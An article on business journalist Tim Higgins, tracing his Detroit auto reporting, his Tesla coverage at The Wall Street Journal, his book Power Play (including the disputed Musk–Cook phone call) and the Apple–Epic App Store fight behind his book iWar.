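# Tim Higgins: from Detroit auto reporter to Wall Street Journal columnist

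## From Detroit car reporter to the Journal's Tesla reporter

Tim Higgins is an American business journalist and a columnist at The Wall Street Journal. His column may interpret events as well as report them, but it is part of the Journal's business coverage, not its opinion pages. He wrote *Power Play* (2021), a history of the electric-car maker Tesla, and *iWar* (2025), about the companies fighting Apple's control of its App Store. He also co-hosts the Journal's interview podcast, *Bold Names*, and often appears on the business channel CNBC. Most of this work concerns Silicon Valley, but Higgins learned the trade in Detroit, where he covered car companies for almost a decade.

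When the Journal hired Higgins, Roush (2016) summarized his career in *WSJ hires Bloomberg's Higgins to cover tech and autos*: he earned a degree from the University of Missouri, covered politics at the Des Moines Register in Iowa and cars at the Detroit Free Press, and joined Bloomberg News in 2010. At Bloomberg he covered cars, then Apple, and then moved to the Washington bureau. He covered money in politics there, according to a memo by Jason Dean, later his editor at the Journal, that Roush (2020) reprinted in *Higgins named WSJ's Apple reporter*.

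| Period | Employer | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | Des Moines Register | Politics |
| Before 2010 | Detroit Free Press | Car industry |
| 2010 to at least December 2013 | Bloomberg News, Detroit | Car industry |
| Between then and August 2016 | Bloomberg News | Apple, then money and politics in Washington |
| August 2016 to August 2020 | The Wall Street Journal, San Francisco | Tesla and car technology |
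| From August 2020 | The Wall Street Journal | Apple, and later the column |

AbeBooks' *Tim Higgins*, an author page, lists his Missouri journalism degree and an M.B.A. from Michigan State University without years, and Roush gives no dates for his time at the Register or the Free Press. Higgins probably moved to Detroit around the middle of the 2000s, since Commonwealth Club's *Tim Higgins*, a notice for a public talk, credits him with "almost a decade" of reporting on the car business from the city, and he was still writing about General Motors in December 2013. He may have earned the M.B.A. during those years, because Michigan State is in the same state, but that is a guess.

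### The Detroit beat

Covering Detroit's carmakers was one of the hardest jobs in American business news around 2009, because General Motors and Chrysler both went through government-funded bankruptcies that year and every large newsroom in the country wanted the story. The Society of American Business Editors and Writers (SABEW) gave breaking-news awards for coverage of the GM bankruptcy to the Free Press, its local rival The Detroit News and The New York Times. The Free Press won a second award for a story headlined "Auto plans shredded". SABEW credited the newspaper and no individual reporters, so Higgins's share in that work is unknown.

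In December 2013 Higgins and Urstadt (2013) published a long article on GM's recovery that gives a better sense of what his beat involved. It opens at the company's Technical Center in Warren, Michigan, near Detroit, where Dan Akerson, the chief executive, addressed about 1,000 engineers and designers on 13 November. GM had just won several prizes for its new cars, but Akerson was not in a mood to celebrate. "You're only as good as your last launch," he told them. Mary Barra, his head of product development, asked him the questions on stage.

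The article then reports that bankruptcy had left GM with lower labor costs, less debt, fewer weak brands and fewer redundant dealers. The company was in its third profitable year in a row. A Barclays analyst expected it to earn about $6 billion in 2013 and thought profit could reach $10 billion in 2017. Moody's had restored GM's investment-grade credit rating after eight years. On 9 December the Treasury announced that it had sold its last GM shares, and it stood to recover about $39 billion of the $50 billion it had put in.

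That leaves taxpayers about $11 billion short, and Higgins and Urstadt report how supporters of the rescue responded. The Center for Automotive Research, a research group in Ann Arbor, estimated that the takeover preserved 2.6 million jobs in 2009 at carmakers and the companies that depend on them. It also estimated that a collapse would have wiped out $284 billion in personal income over two years and cost the federal government $105 billion in unemployment benefits and lost Social Security contributions. These estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened to suppliers if Washington had let GM fail. The article attributes them to the center without endorsing them.

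A reporter on this beat had to follow a company's balance sheet, factories, new models and politics, and know the executives well enough to describe how they behaved in person. The beat already included Tesla. Higgins and Urstadt wrote that Akerson followed the company closely and openly admired its ability to build a brand.

### The Barra scoop

Higgins's best-known scoop appeared on 10 December 2013, when Bloomberg published *GM Said to Choose Barra as First Female CEO of Automaker*. It reported that GM was about to name Barra to succeed Akerson, which would make her the first woman to run a global car company.

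The news came from a single source, whom Bloomberg described as familiar with the effort and did not name because the discussions were private. The source also said that Akerson would tell employees that day that he was stepping down in January, and that GM would probably make the change public the same day. A GM spokesman did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Bloomberg also listed the three men Barra had beaten: Mark Reuss, who ran GM in North America; Dan Ammann, the chief financial officer; and Steve Girsky, the vice chairman.

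Bloomberg was hours ahead of GM at most. A blog post that copied the opening of the story, *Guess who this is?* (2013), is time-stamped 8:46 a.m. Eastern, though that may be the time of an update rather than the first version. The same morning, Schreiber (2013) wrote in *Breaking News* that Detroit radio stations already had the story and that Akerson would make a formal announcement "later this morning". GM announced it that Tuesday. According to DW's *GM chooses first female CEO* (2013), Akerson was to leave on 15 January, at least six months earlier than he had planned, after learning that his wife had an advanced illness. Bloomberg's first report gave the correct month but not the reason.

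The Associated Press also had the story, according to Stampler's *General Motors Reportedly Naming First Female CEO* (2013), which credited both it and Bloomberg, each with an unnamed source. Advisor.ca's *GM to name first female CEO* (2013) credits only Bloomberg. The choice did not greatly surprise people who followed the company. Fortune (2013) noted that Akerson had signaled in August, with a big promotion, that Barra was the most likely successor. Its writer had already drafted a similar prediction for the magazine's next issue when the news broke.

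Higgins and his colleagues had confirmation and timing, plus a good deal of material that nobody can gather in a morning. Their report quotes a March interview in which Barra described her first years in a Pontiac plant, where there were few women ("It makes you harder"). It also quotes Akerson's prediction in September that a "car gal" would one day run one of the Detroit companies. Akerson had asked Barra to cut costs by getting purchasing and product development to work together, and the report gives an early example, in which engineers and suppliers redesigned the driver's knee air bag to fit several models without a new dashboard for each. The example shows how a product chief saves money in a business where each part goes into a great many cars, and a reporter without a car beat would probably not have had it ready.

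Higgins has the byline on the version that followed GM's announcement, *General Motors Co. Chooses Barra as First Female CEO of Global Automaker* (Higgins, 2013). Its web address still contained the earlier "said to choose" wording, which suggests that Bloomberg rewrote the same article as the day went on. SABEW's *2013 Best in Business Honorees* lists Higgins, Jeff Green, Carol Hymowitz, Laura Colby and Bryant Urstadt as joint winners of the prize for breaking news by a news agency. The judges called the work "clearly a step ahead of the competition" and praised its new angles on the appointment. Given the Associated Press report, Bloomberg's lead was probably small, so the praise for depth is easier to support than the praise for speed.

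Roush's hiring notice calls Higgins a five-time finalist for the Livingston Awards, including once for the Barra news, and later author biographies repeat the number. The awards give $10,000 prizes to journalists under 35 for local, national and international reporting. The University of Michigan's *Livingston Awards finalists move to final round of judging* (2014) lists Higgins among 19 finalist entries in national reporting for work done in 2013. The finalists in all the categories made up the top tenth of the entries. The list gives names and outlets without story titles, but the year and the employer fit the Barra scoop.

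That establishes one of the five places. The only evidence for the other four is the hiring notice and the biographies, which came from his employers and publishers. The total could be right, since he was still under the age limit for work done in 2013 and could have entered in every one of his Free Press and early Bloomberg years.

### Tesla, 2016 to 2020

Higgins joined the Journal in August 2016 to cover technology and cars from San Francisco. Five months earlier, Tesla had unveiled the Model 3, its first car for the mass market, promising a starting price of $35,000. The company's future now depended on whether it could run a high-volume car factory, the subject Higgins had spent his Detroit years covering.

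When Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, launched the Model 3 at a stage show in July 2017, the company expected to be making 20,000 a month by the end of December (Jamaica Gleaner, 2017). From July through September it made 260. Its goal for that period had been 1,500, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Model 3 Production Is Jammed Up Because Parts Are Being Handmade*. The Gleaner put the industry's normal pace at about one car a minute, which would produce 260 cars in under four and a half hours. Tesla blamed a production "bottleneck" without identifying it, and insisted that there were "no fundamental issues with the Model 3 production or supply chain" (24/7 Wall St., 2017).

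On Friday 6 October, within days of those figures, Higgins reported in the Journal that workers at the plant in Fremont, California, were still building major portions of the Model 3 by hand in early September because the automated assembly line was not ready. Tesla had created a special area in the factory for this work and had not told its customers or investors, according to The Truth About Cars' summary of the story, *Tesla Delays Big Rig, Tries to Ramp Up Model 3 Production* (2017). Fortune (2017) highlighted what workers had told the Journal about the body panels, which people were positioning and welding even though Tesla had intended the job for precision robots. The robots were in place by the time the story ran.

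Higgins's background shows most clearly in the detail about the panels. A car body starts as a set of pressed metal panels. In a mass-market plant, machines hold the panels in exactly the right position while robots weld them, so that every body comes out the same and the doors, glass and trim fit without adjustment. Makers of very expensive cars sometimes have people do this work, but people are slower and no two bodies come out quite alike. Jalopnik called building bodies by hand extremely unusual for a car meant to sell in volume. Musk had for years described the factory as "the machine that builds the machine", but the Journal's sources described a factory in which an important part did not yet work.

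Akerson's engineers in Warren used "launch" to mean the whole process of getting a new model out of the factory in good order. Tesla's July launch was an event with a stage. A reporter trained in Detroit would naturally ask about the factory rather than the event, and the October story reads as if Higgins did so.

Tesla replied with a statement that began by claiming the Journal had "relentlessly attacked Tesla with misleading articles" for more than a decade, and that most of them "push or exceed the boundaries of journalistic integrity". 24/7 Wall St. compared this with President Trump's charge of "fake news". Some readers routinely took Tesla's side in such disputes. Healey (2017) wrote about the same problems the next month in *Tesla Production Troubles May Be Continuing Due to Design Changes, Hiring Issues*. He expected accusations of "Tesla-bashing" and argued in advance that the delays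 were news partly because Tesla had made the promises itself.

The story relied on people the Journal did not name, so an outsider has to judge its accuracy by what came afterwards. Within weeks, Gizmodo Australia wrote that Tesla "vehemently disputed" the report, but also cited two people familiar with the matter who had talked to Jalopnik and supported it. They add only slight support, because they were also anonymous and may have been the same people who talked to Higgins.

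At the start of November, Tesla attributed the slow start mainly to trouble making battery packs at its battery plant, the Gigafactory. Healey reported that it also moved its goal of 5,000 cars a week from the end of 2017 to "late" in the first quarter of 2018. Tesla's explanation does not contradict the reports of hand assembly, but if battery packs were arriving at a handful a day, a finished body line in Fremont would not have produced many more cars. Jalopnik went beyond the evidence in presenting hand assembly as the source of the shortfall. Fortune more carefully described hand welding as one of the bottlenecks.

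At the start of July 2018, half a year after the original target date, Tesla was still just short of making 5,000 cars a week. By then, as Morris (2018) recounted, Musk had said that too much reliance on automation had caused most of the gap, and Tesla had spent months rethinking its whole production process while still building cars. Musk's admission agrees with Higgins's sources that the trouble lay in automated equipment that could not do what Tesla had promised investors. It does not prove that anyone welded panels by hand in September 2017, and it could apply to the battery plant as easily as to the body line. But because Tesla had to rebuild its way of making cars in the nine months after it claimed "no fundamental issues," the Journal's report has held up much better on the main point than Tesla's statement.

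In the same year Higgins also worked with Jack Nicas, Ianthe Jeanne Dugan and Mike Spector on a group of stories about self-driving cars at Tesla, Google and Uber. SABEW's *2017 Best in Business Honorees with Judges’ Comments* lists the stories as the winner of the transportation prize for large newsrooms. The judges wrote that the stories raised concerns about safety, tensions with Detroit and the theft of intellectual property. Unlike most reporters in San Francisco, Higgins was already familiar with the tensions with Detroit. Technology companies wanted to remake a product that the old carmakers knew how to build, and each side needed something the other had.

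A year later, SABEW's *2018 Best in Business Contest Winners and Honorees* gives the technology prize for large newsrooms to "Elon Musk", a Journal entry by Higgins, Susan Pulliam, Liz Hoffman, Tripp Mickle and Rolfe Winkler. This prize and the previous year's are the two Dean meant in his August 2020 memo, which said that Higgins's work with colleagues on Musk and autonomous driving had won twice in three years. Dean also praised a "string of high-impact scoops" and singled out recent pieces on how Musk had managed his company during the pandemic. Dean was announcing a new assignment, so he was not a neutral judge, but SABEW's lists confirm the two prizes.

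All the SABEW awards Higgins won under his own name, including the Barra award, were shared with other reporters. His only solo honor was a SABEW honorable mention for commentary on "Elon Musk's Embrace of Politics", which he received after becoming a columnist. Other entries that year covered the collapse of Baltimore's Key Bridge, which dates the work to 2024.

In the memo, Dean moved Higgins to the Apple beat to replace Mickle, his co-winner from 2018, who was leaving to write a book. Higgins had a book about Tesla on the way, and Dean kept him covering the company until the Journal could find a successor.

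## How he reported Power Play, and what was disputed

Higgins already had *Power Play* (2021) on the way when he moved to the Apple beat. In an interview for The Irish Times' *Elon Musk*, he said that in 2018 he thought he was writing about "this spectacular collapse of Tesla". His contract with the publisher Doubleday became public in January 2019. Tesla then recovered, and the book became an explanation of how the company survived. Kirkus Reviews' *Power Play* gives the American publication date as 3 August 2021, by which time Tesla was the world's most valuable carmaker.

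### Sources and access

Higgins got much of his inside material from current and former Tesla executives whom he does not name. He interviewed hundreds of people, according to a review in The Times quoted by Penguin Australia. Hughey (2023), in *'Power Play' doesn't disappoint*, counted 21 pages of source notes for the book's 28 chapters.

Higgins writes much of the book as scenes, including many he did not witness. In the first chapter, JB Straubel, the engineer behind Tesla's batteries, stays up one night in 2003 with Gene Berdichevsky, a member of Stanford's solar car team. They work out how far a car could travel on thousands of small lithium-ion cells. At sunrise they hit some charged cells with a hammer and watch them shoot off like rockets. Higgins quotes Straubel ("This needs to be done") as if he had been there.

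The two men filmed the hammer experiment, so part of that scene may survive on video. Most conversations leave no recording. In another scene, which The New Republic quoted, Musk jabs a finger toward the chest of an executive, Peter Rawlinson, and screams "I don't believe you!" Somebody had to recall that for Higgins, probably years later. Readers are safer treating such dialogue as the gist of what people said than as a transcript.

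The book's publisher says Higgins interviewed Musk several times, while other writers have said it contains no interviews with him. Russ Mitchell, who covered Tesla for the Los Angeles Times, wrote in *A deep new history of Tesla takes the shine off Elon Musk* (2021) that Musk "apparently did not participate".

The prologue clears up most of this. Higgins describes visiting Musk in June 2018 at the Fremont factory, where Musk was sleeping on the floor and had not changed his T-shirt in three days. Musk assured him that everything would work out. A few weeks later Musk phoned him in a much darker mood and complained that he did not even want the job. News of the book contract was still about half a year away, so Higgins was probably talking to him for the Journal. When Higgins later asked him questions for the book, Musk answered with one dismissive sentence.

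### The argument in three parts

Higgins built the book around Musk's plan for Tesla. Given (2022) sums up that plan in *Electric ambition*: make an expensive sports car to attract attention, then a luxury sedan to compete with German carmakers, then a car for ordinary people.

Part one, "A Really Expensive Car", covers the Roadster sports car and the people who started Tesla before Musk ran it. Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning founded the company in 2003, and Musk put up $6.35 million of the first $6.5 million. Eberhard was gone by the end of 2007. Much of the early engineering went into stopping one overheated battery cell from setting fire to the rest. Straubel's team spaced the cells a few millimeters apart, ran a tube of liquid between them and packed the gaps with a mineral mixture, so the neighboring cells absorbed the heat without catching fire.

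In "The Best Car", about the Model S sedan, Higgins describes what Tesla gave up to develop the car quickly. German carmakers drove test cars six million miles over two winters to find faults. At Tesla, Philippe Chain got Musk to agree to the equivalent of one million miles in six months, but only if the tests did not delay production. Tesla would therefore find some faults after production began, when fixing them meant expensive late changes and recalls. Hughey recommends the passage to anyone who wants a quick picture of how Musk thinks.

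"A Car for Everybody" covers the battery factory, the Model 3 and the crisis of 2018. That August, Musk announced that he had the funding to take Tesla off the stock market, a claim Mitchell calls fake. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought charges, and Musk gave up the chairmanship in the settlement.

Throughout the book, Higgins argues that Musk was necessary to Tesla but did not build it by willpower. Near the end he calls the company's rise "much more complex than one man's moxie". He told The Irish Times that he wanted to get past the myth that Tesla succeeded because Musk slept at the factory. He had seen a pillow on a chair next to Musk and did not dispute Musk's sacrifice, but he objected to a version of the story that left out the engineers and managers who had also made sacrifices.

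### Why Tesla needed people to believe in it

In the prologue, Higgins calls Musk's way of financing Tesla a "confidence game". Readers can check that claim against the figures he gives for March 2016, when Musk unveiled the Model 3. Tesla was burning about $500 million a quarter and had $1.4 billion in free cash. Musk told the crowd that more than 115,000 people had each put down $1,000, and within weeks Tesla claimed over 500,000 reservations.

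| Money | Amount | Time it buys at $500 million a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash | $1.4 billion | About 8 months |
| 115,000 deposits | $115 million | About 3 weeks |
| 500,000 deposits | $500 million | 3 months |

The free cash would have lasted until about December 2016, which agrees with Higgins's statement that Tesla was on course to run out by the end of the year. All the deposits would have carried Tesla into March 2017. But Tesla planned to have only a few thousand cars ready by the end of 2017, and to reach 5,000 a week around the middle of 2018. Operating until then at the same rate of spending would have taken about $4.5 billion. Tesla had $1.9 billion, including the deposits, which were advance payments for cars it still had to build.

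Somebody else had to supply the missing $2.6 billion or so, and the price of Tesla's shares decided how painful that would be. Higgins writes that in 2018 investors valued the company at $60 billion, and that it would have been worth $6 billion if they had judged it as they judged General Motors. Raising $2.6 billion means selling new shares worth about 4% of a $60 billion company. For a $6 billion company the figure is 43%. (Higgins also turns the comparison around, with GM worth $340 billion instead of $43 billion. That implies a premium of about eight times rather than ten, so he may have used more than one measure.)

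Reaching the production target would not have ended the problem either. At 5,000 cars a week, Tesla would make 260,000 a year. Higgins puts the industry's average operating profit at about $2,800 a car, which would give Tesla roughly $730 million a year when it was burning $2 billion. The comparison is rough because part of that spending went into future production. Still, it explains why the deposits mattered more as evidence of demand than as cash. Half a million people were waiting for a car that did not exist, which gave investors a reason to pay for the factory.

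The figures support Higgins's claim that Tesla depended on people believing in it, but they do not show that Musk was a swindler. Any new carmaker would need outsiders' money for years before it sold many cars. "Confidence game" usually means a swindle, though, and Higgins ends the prologue by asking whether Musk is an underdog, an antihero, a con man or some mixture. Whether Musk was running a con depends on whether he believed his own promises, which a balance sheet cannot show.

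### The phone call with Tim Cook

The most disputed passage in the book describes a phone call between Musk and Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, shortly before the Model 3 unveiling in 2016. Mitchell opened his review with it on 30 July 2021, four days before the book's publication, and news sites quickly repeated it.

In the story, Tesla is in serious financial trouble and Cook suggests that Apple buy it. Musk is interested, provided he becomes chief executive. Cook has no objection, since Apple kept the founders of Beats when it bought that company in 2014. In the version that MacRumors' *Elon Musk Reportedly Demanded to Become Apple CEO* (2021) quoted from the review, Musk then explains that he means chief executive of Apple, and Cook swears at him and hangs up.

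Peters writes in *Elon Musk and Apple deny wild story* that the book's source for Cook's curse was a former aide who heard Musk retell the exchange. InsideEVs quotes a similar attribution, to "people who heard Musk's version of events". Higgins did not claim to have a source who had listened to the call.

Musk denied it the same day, tweeting, "Cook & I have never spoken or written to each other ever" (Transport Topics, *Elon Musk Denies Talking Apple-Tesla Merger With Tim Cook*). He added that he had once asked for a meeting about Apple buying Tesla and that nobody had proposed any conditions. He had already told part of this story before the book appeared, saying in December 2020 that he had approached Cook during the "darkest days" of the Model 3 about selling Tesla for about $60 billion, a tenth of its value by December 2020, and that Cook had refused to meet him (Gurman, 2020, *Elon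 Musk*).

Cook's denial also came before the book. In April 2021 the journalist Kara Swisher asked him on her New York Times podcast, *Sway*, about the meeting Musk said Cook had refused. "I've never spoken to Elon," Cook replied, and he praised Tesla. In July, when reporters asked Apple about the call, the company sent them to this interview, according to the CNN report that WRAL TechWire carried. Cook was answering a question about a different episode, but if he had never spoken to Musk, the call cannot have happened.

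Higgins stood by the passage. He tweeted that Musk had "plenty of opportunities" to comment but did not take them, and that the anecdote came from people who had heard Musk himself describe the conversation at the time (iPhone in Canada's *Elon Musk Denies Story of Tim Cook Suggesting Apple Should Acquire Tesla* reproduced the tweet). In other comments that Peters collected, Higgins said that the story had circulated inside Tesla while the company was struggling with the Model X, its first SUV, and that Apple had declined several chances to comment.

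This is a narrower claim than the headlines made. Higgins was vouching only that Musk told the story, and Cook could not know what Musk told his staff. Musk, who would know, denied that too. In a further tweet, included in Coinspeaker's *Elon Musk, Tim Cook Deny Meeting to Discuss Tesla Acquisition*, he wrote that he had never expressed any interest in running Apple "to anyone". His account therefore conflicts with that of people whose names are not public. Neither side supported its account with a recording, a message or a named witness.

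There is little other evidence. Photographs show Musk and Cook at a meeting with Donald Trump in December 2016, with only Safra Catz of Oracle sitting between them, but CNN could not establish whether they spoke. Even a greeting would make both men's denials literally false, but it would not be evidence of a call earlier in the year. They had certainly talked by November 2022, when Musk thanked Cook for showing him around Apple's headquarters and reported a "good conversation" about Twitter's place in the App Store, according to Fortune (2022).

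There are at least three possible explanations. The call may have happened, in which case two chief executives have made false public statements about it. Higgins's sources may have misremembered or embellished what they heard. Or Musk may have told his staff a tall tale about Cook, who would not meet him. The third explanation is still a guess, but it is the easiest to reconcile with the rest of the evidence, because Cook and the sources could all be truthful and only Musk would have to be wrong about what he once said.

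*Tesla Power Play*, an article on the Tesla-friendly news site Teslarati, argued that Higgins had taken too great a risk by printing a story that both participants denied. Teslarati consulted Emma Frances Bloomfield, a communication scholar at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, who put the burden of proof on the author. She thought a writer with good reason to believe such a story could tell it if he made clear that the people involved disputed it.

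Higgins seems to have done most of that. According to Teslarati, he included Cook's denial but left out Musk's December 2020 tweet, though the same article also says he reported that both men claimed never to have spoken. He had less control over how others handled the caveats afterward. Mitchell retold the call in the present tense, like a scene from a film, and readers can easily remember Cook's answer and forget the former aide.

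### Musk's dismissals and the reviews

Musk also rejected the book as a whole. Higgins writes in the author's note that he gave Musk "numerous opportunities to comment on the stories, facts, and characterizations" and that Musk identified no specific errors. Musk's entire reply was, "Most, but not all, of what you read in this book is nonsense." On the day Mitchell's review appeared, Musk tweeted that Higgins had "managed to make his book both false *and* boring".

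Nobody can check either statement, because Musk did not say which parts he considered nonsense, and in his first reply he conceded that some of the book is right. He did answer one story in detail, the Cook call, and his objection to it deserves to be taken seriously.

Mitchell was better placed than most reviewers to test the rest, because he had covered Tesla since 2016. He wrote that whenever Higgins dealt with facts and situations Mitchell knew himself, "he's right on the button, every time", and that if there was any nonsense in the book, Higgins was not the source of it. He also thought the book did not break much news, which makes his endorsement more believable, since a reporter on the same beat would already know much of what was in it. But Mitchell could vouch only for what he knew, and he gave no sign of having confirmed the Cook call. He was also not neutral about Tesla. His review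 lists many of Musk's unkept promises, including a million robotaxis by the end of 2020.

Walter Isaacson, the biographer of Apple co-founder Steve Jobs, reviewed the book for The New York Times and called it "deeply reported and business-savvy", a line Penguin Random House uses to sell it. Isaacson was praising the amount of reporting and Higgins's grasp of business, which is different from the kind of check Mitchell made.

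Other critics pointed to gaps in what Higgins covered. The Washington Post's reviewer called the book exceptional business journalism but wanted a rigorous look at Tesla's effect on the environment. Camila Domonoske of NPR noted in WRVO's *Tale Of Tesla, Elon Musk Is Inherently Dramatic And Compellingly Told* (2021) that Higgins pays little attention to Tesla's self-driving software.

The New Republic objected to the book's argument. Its reviewer thought that Musk had long cultivated an image that contrasted his vision with his pettiness, and that Higgins had therefore ended up repeating Tesla's own publicity while Musk's behavior drew attention away from problems such as battery fires. This is partly fair, since the prologue presents Musk as a possible antihero. But the chapters on batteries and testing cover the engineering problems the reviewer wanted people to notice, and much of the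 review draws on those chapters.

The publisher calls *Power Play* a Wall Street Journal business bestseller, according to the book's Goodreads page. That list belongs to Higgins's own newspaper, and the label doesn't include a sales figure.

### Can anyone check an anonymous source?

Several reviewers regretted how many of the book's sources were anonymous. Curt Schleier, in the Minnesota Star Tribune's *'Power Play'* (2021), found the anonymity unfortunate but understandable. The reviewer for Shepherd Express called material from anonymous interviews "unproveable" but found the portrait of Musk plausible.

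The objection is right about the Cook call but too strong for much of the book, because other people can check a source's claims about factories and money against other evidence. Musk admitted in 2018 that he had relied too much on robots, and he also told Higgins so in person at the factory. His admission supported the accounts of unnamed workers in the Journal's story about hand-built cars.

Anonymity also hides motives, which is a more serious difficulty for a book about a company that fired so many people. Higgins tells how a line worker showed Musk a fix for a screeching car window, and how Musk turned on the manufacturing executive John Ensign for not knowing about it. Ensign lost his job. People who left Tesla this way know a great deal about Musk and have good reason to dislike him, and readers can't judge how much that dislike has colored a story without knowing who told it. Higgins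 knew the names and could make allowances, but readers have to trust that he did, so Mitchell's independent knowledge of Tesla counts for more than the general praise.

Naming the source would not have removed the risk of error. Isaacson later wrote a biography of Musk, with extraordinary access to him. Fortune (2023) reported that, days before the book came out in September 2023, Isaacson admitted a significant mistake in its account of a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. He had written that Musk secretly ordered engineers to switch off Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over Crimea. Isaacson said he had misunderstood the Starlink policy from his conversations with Musk.

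## The Apple beat and the book iWar

Higgins already knew Apple from his work at Bloomberg when he took over the beat in August 2020. In the memo Roush reprinted, Dean added that Higgins had also written about Apple's ambitions to build a car while covering Tesla. Mickle, his predecessor, had already written about Apple's competitive practices in the App Store, essentially the only place iPhone owners could get software.

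Dean sent the memo on Thursday 6 August and said that Higgins would start the following week. On 13 August Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, deliberately broke Apple's payment rules. Apple removed the game from the App Store the same day, and Epic sued. Higgins had been on the beat for less than a week, and the dispute eventually led to his second book.

### What Apple takes from a payment

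Apple charges almost nothing to developers who give their apps away. When an app sells something digital, such as a music subscription or a costume for a game character, Apple has traditionally required customers to pay through its own system and has kept up to 30%. In *Who Dares Challenge Apple's Empire?*, a summary of his book for the Next Big Idea Club, Higgins calls this a royalty on digital goods that people use on Apple's devices. Apple doesn't charge it on physical goods bought through an app, such as sneakers.

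Spotify, the music streaming company, felt the effect when Apple launched a rival service in 2015. Apple Music cost $9.99 a month. Spotify charged the same on its website but listed its iPhone subscription at $12.99 to cover the commission, according to iClarified's *How Spotify's Decade-Long Battle With Apple Helped Reshape Global App Store Rules* (2025), which summarizes a Journal article that Higgins adapted from the book. At the rates Apple described in 2019, and leaving out card fees, one monthly payment divides like this:

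| How the customer pays Spotify | Price | Apple takes | Spotify keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the website | $9.99 | $0 | $9.99 |
| In the app, first year (30%) | $12.99 | $3.90 | $9.09 |
| In the app, later years (15%) | $12.99 | $1.95 | $11.04 |

Over two years, Spotify would have earned about $242 from the iPhone subscriber and $240 from the website subscriber, so the higher price roughly offset the commission. But the iPhone subscriber paid $3 a month more than Apple Music cost, and Apple paid no commission on its own service. If Spotify had matched Apple's price inside the app, it would have kept $6.99 a month in the first year.

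Epic had a different problem. It gave *Fortnite* away and sold virtual currency, and it wanted to give outside developers most of the profit for creating new things for players to do. Of every $10 a player spent on an iPhone, Apple took $3. If Epic gave those developers more than half of the remaining $7, it would keep less than $3.50, at most slightly more than Apple.

After Musk bought Twitter, now X, he delayed its paid version, Twitter Blue, and blamed Apple's commission, which he called a "secret 30% tax on everything" and "literally 10 times higher than it should be", according to Hogg (2023). A tenth of 30% is 3%, roughly what it costs to process a card payment, so Musk was pricing the commission as if Apple only processed payments.

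In *Addressing Spotify's claims* (2019), Apple argued that Spotify wanted "all the benefits of a free app without being free". Apple said it had brought Spotify its iPhone customers, supplied the tools to build the app, distributed more than 300 million copies and built a payment system that people trusted. It also said that it charged nothing for 84% of apps, including those that made money from advertising or sold physical goods, and that only a "tiny fraction" of Spotify's subscriptions involved a commission.

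Apple also defends its control of the store on safety grounds. At an appeal hearing in 2022, its lawyer Mark Perry said the "walled garden" kept out "fraudsters, 'pornsters' and hackers", as Fortune (2022) reported. Epic's lawyer replied that it kept out only competitors.

The 84% figure counts apps rather than money, so it doesn't show whether 30% is a fair price for the developers who pay. Court documents in Higgins's article put the store's profit margin above 75%, so the commission far exceeds the cost of running the store. But that doesn't by itself make the fee unfair, because Apple presents it as a royalty, and owners of popular inventions can normally charge more than their costs. The harder question is whether developers have an alternative to Apple's store, which Epic asked a court to decide.

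### Project Liberty and the 2021 trial

In April 2021, shortly before the trial, the Journal published Higgins's account of how Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, had planned the fight. Fox Business republished it as *Fortnite's mastermind goes to battle with Apple*. Sweeney had code-named the plan Project Liberty, and as many as 200 employees, lawyers and publicists worked on it.

Much of the story comes from emails and testimony in the court file. By May 2020 Epic had decided to slip its own payment system into *Fortnite* through a hotfix, a kind of update that developers usually reserve for security bugs. Sweeney did not write to Tim Cook asking for an exemption from the rules until late June. Apple refused on 10 July, and its lawyer pointed out that Epic itself collected royalties from games built with its software. At about 2 a.m. on 13 August, Sweeney told Apple that Epic would no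 longer follow its payment rules, and hours later Epic switched the new system on. The plan depended on Apple rejecting the new system, and an internal email about that moment read, "The battle begins. It's going to be fun!"

Higgins also found a precedent from 2017, when Epic briefly let *Fortnite* players on Sony's PlayStation compete with players on Microsoft's Xbox, then withdrew the feature and called it a mistake. Players who had seen that it was possible blamed Sony for blocking it, and after months of negotiation Sony gave in. For Sony's side, Higgins relied on anonymous sources, who said executives felt Epic had backed them into a corner.

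When the trial opened in Oakland on 3 May, Sweeney testified that he had sued to stand up for developers, while Apple claimed that Epic wanted to "revive flagging interest in Fortnite", according to Nayak (2021), in *Epic CEO slams Apple as high-profile trial over App Store fees starts*. Higgins had already reported an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that players' spending in the game on Apple devices had fallen from almost $180 million in the third quarter of 2018 to $70 million in the first quarter of 2020. Epic denied that the game was fading and cited 350 million registered accounts, but that total was weak evidence because it included people who signed up once and never came back.

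A board presentation in the court file called Apple's 30% commission an "existential issue" for the plan to turn *Fortnite* into a platform for other people's creations. That explains the lawsuit better than a wish to save the commission on *Fortnite* alone. Apple's share of $70 million is $21 million a quarter, and Sweeney later put the cost of the fight at more than $1 billion in legal fees and lost revenue, enough to pay Apple at that rate for about 12 years. Sweeney could believe the fee was unjust to all developers and also need to get rid of it for his own business.

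Higgins had much firmer evidence here than for the disputed phone call between Musk and Cook in *Power Play*, because anyone could read the emails and see who had written them. But the record was biased toward Apple, which had filed the emails and testimony in the story, including a manager's complaint about Epic's "middle-of-the-night calls and texts", and had naturally chosen material that made Epic look calculating. Epic was calculating, but readers in April 2021 learned more about its private discussions than about Apple's.

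In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later presided over Musk v. OpenAI, decided nine of the ten counts in Apple's favor. She did not find that Apple was an illegal monopolist. On the remaining count, she ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways to pay.

### The argument of iWar

Harper Business published *iWar* on 16 September 2025. The book opens in the federal courtroom during the pandemic, with Cook facing Sweeney's challenge, according to Kirkus Reviews' *iWAR*. The American publisher's description names four challengers: Sweeney, Spotify's Daniel Ek, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and Musk. Penguin's *iWar* (2025), the page for the British edition, leaves out Zuckerberg and adds Pony Ma, whose company Tencent owns the Chinese app WeChat. Tencent had also bought 40% of Sweeney's company, Epic, in 2012.

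Higgins argues that Apple created a place where customers wanted to stay, then wrote the rules for every company that needed to reach them. One of his examples is the color of text messages. On an iPhone, messages sent to other iPhones appear in blue bubbles and those sent to Android phones appear in green, and the blue bubbles became a status symbol. Some people at Apple wanted to offer its messaging service on Android, but a senior executive objected in an email that this would remove an obstacle to iPhone families "giving their kids Android phones".

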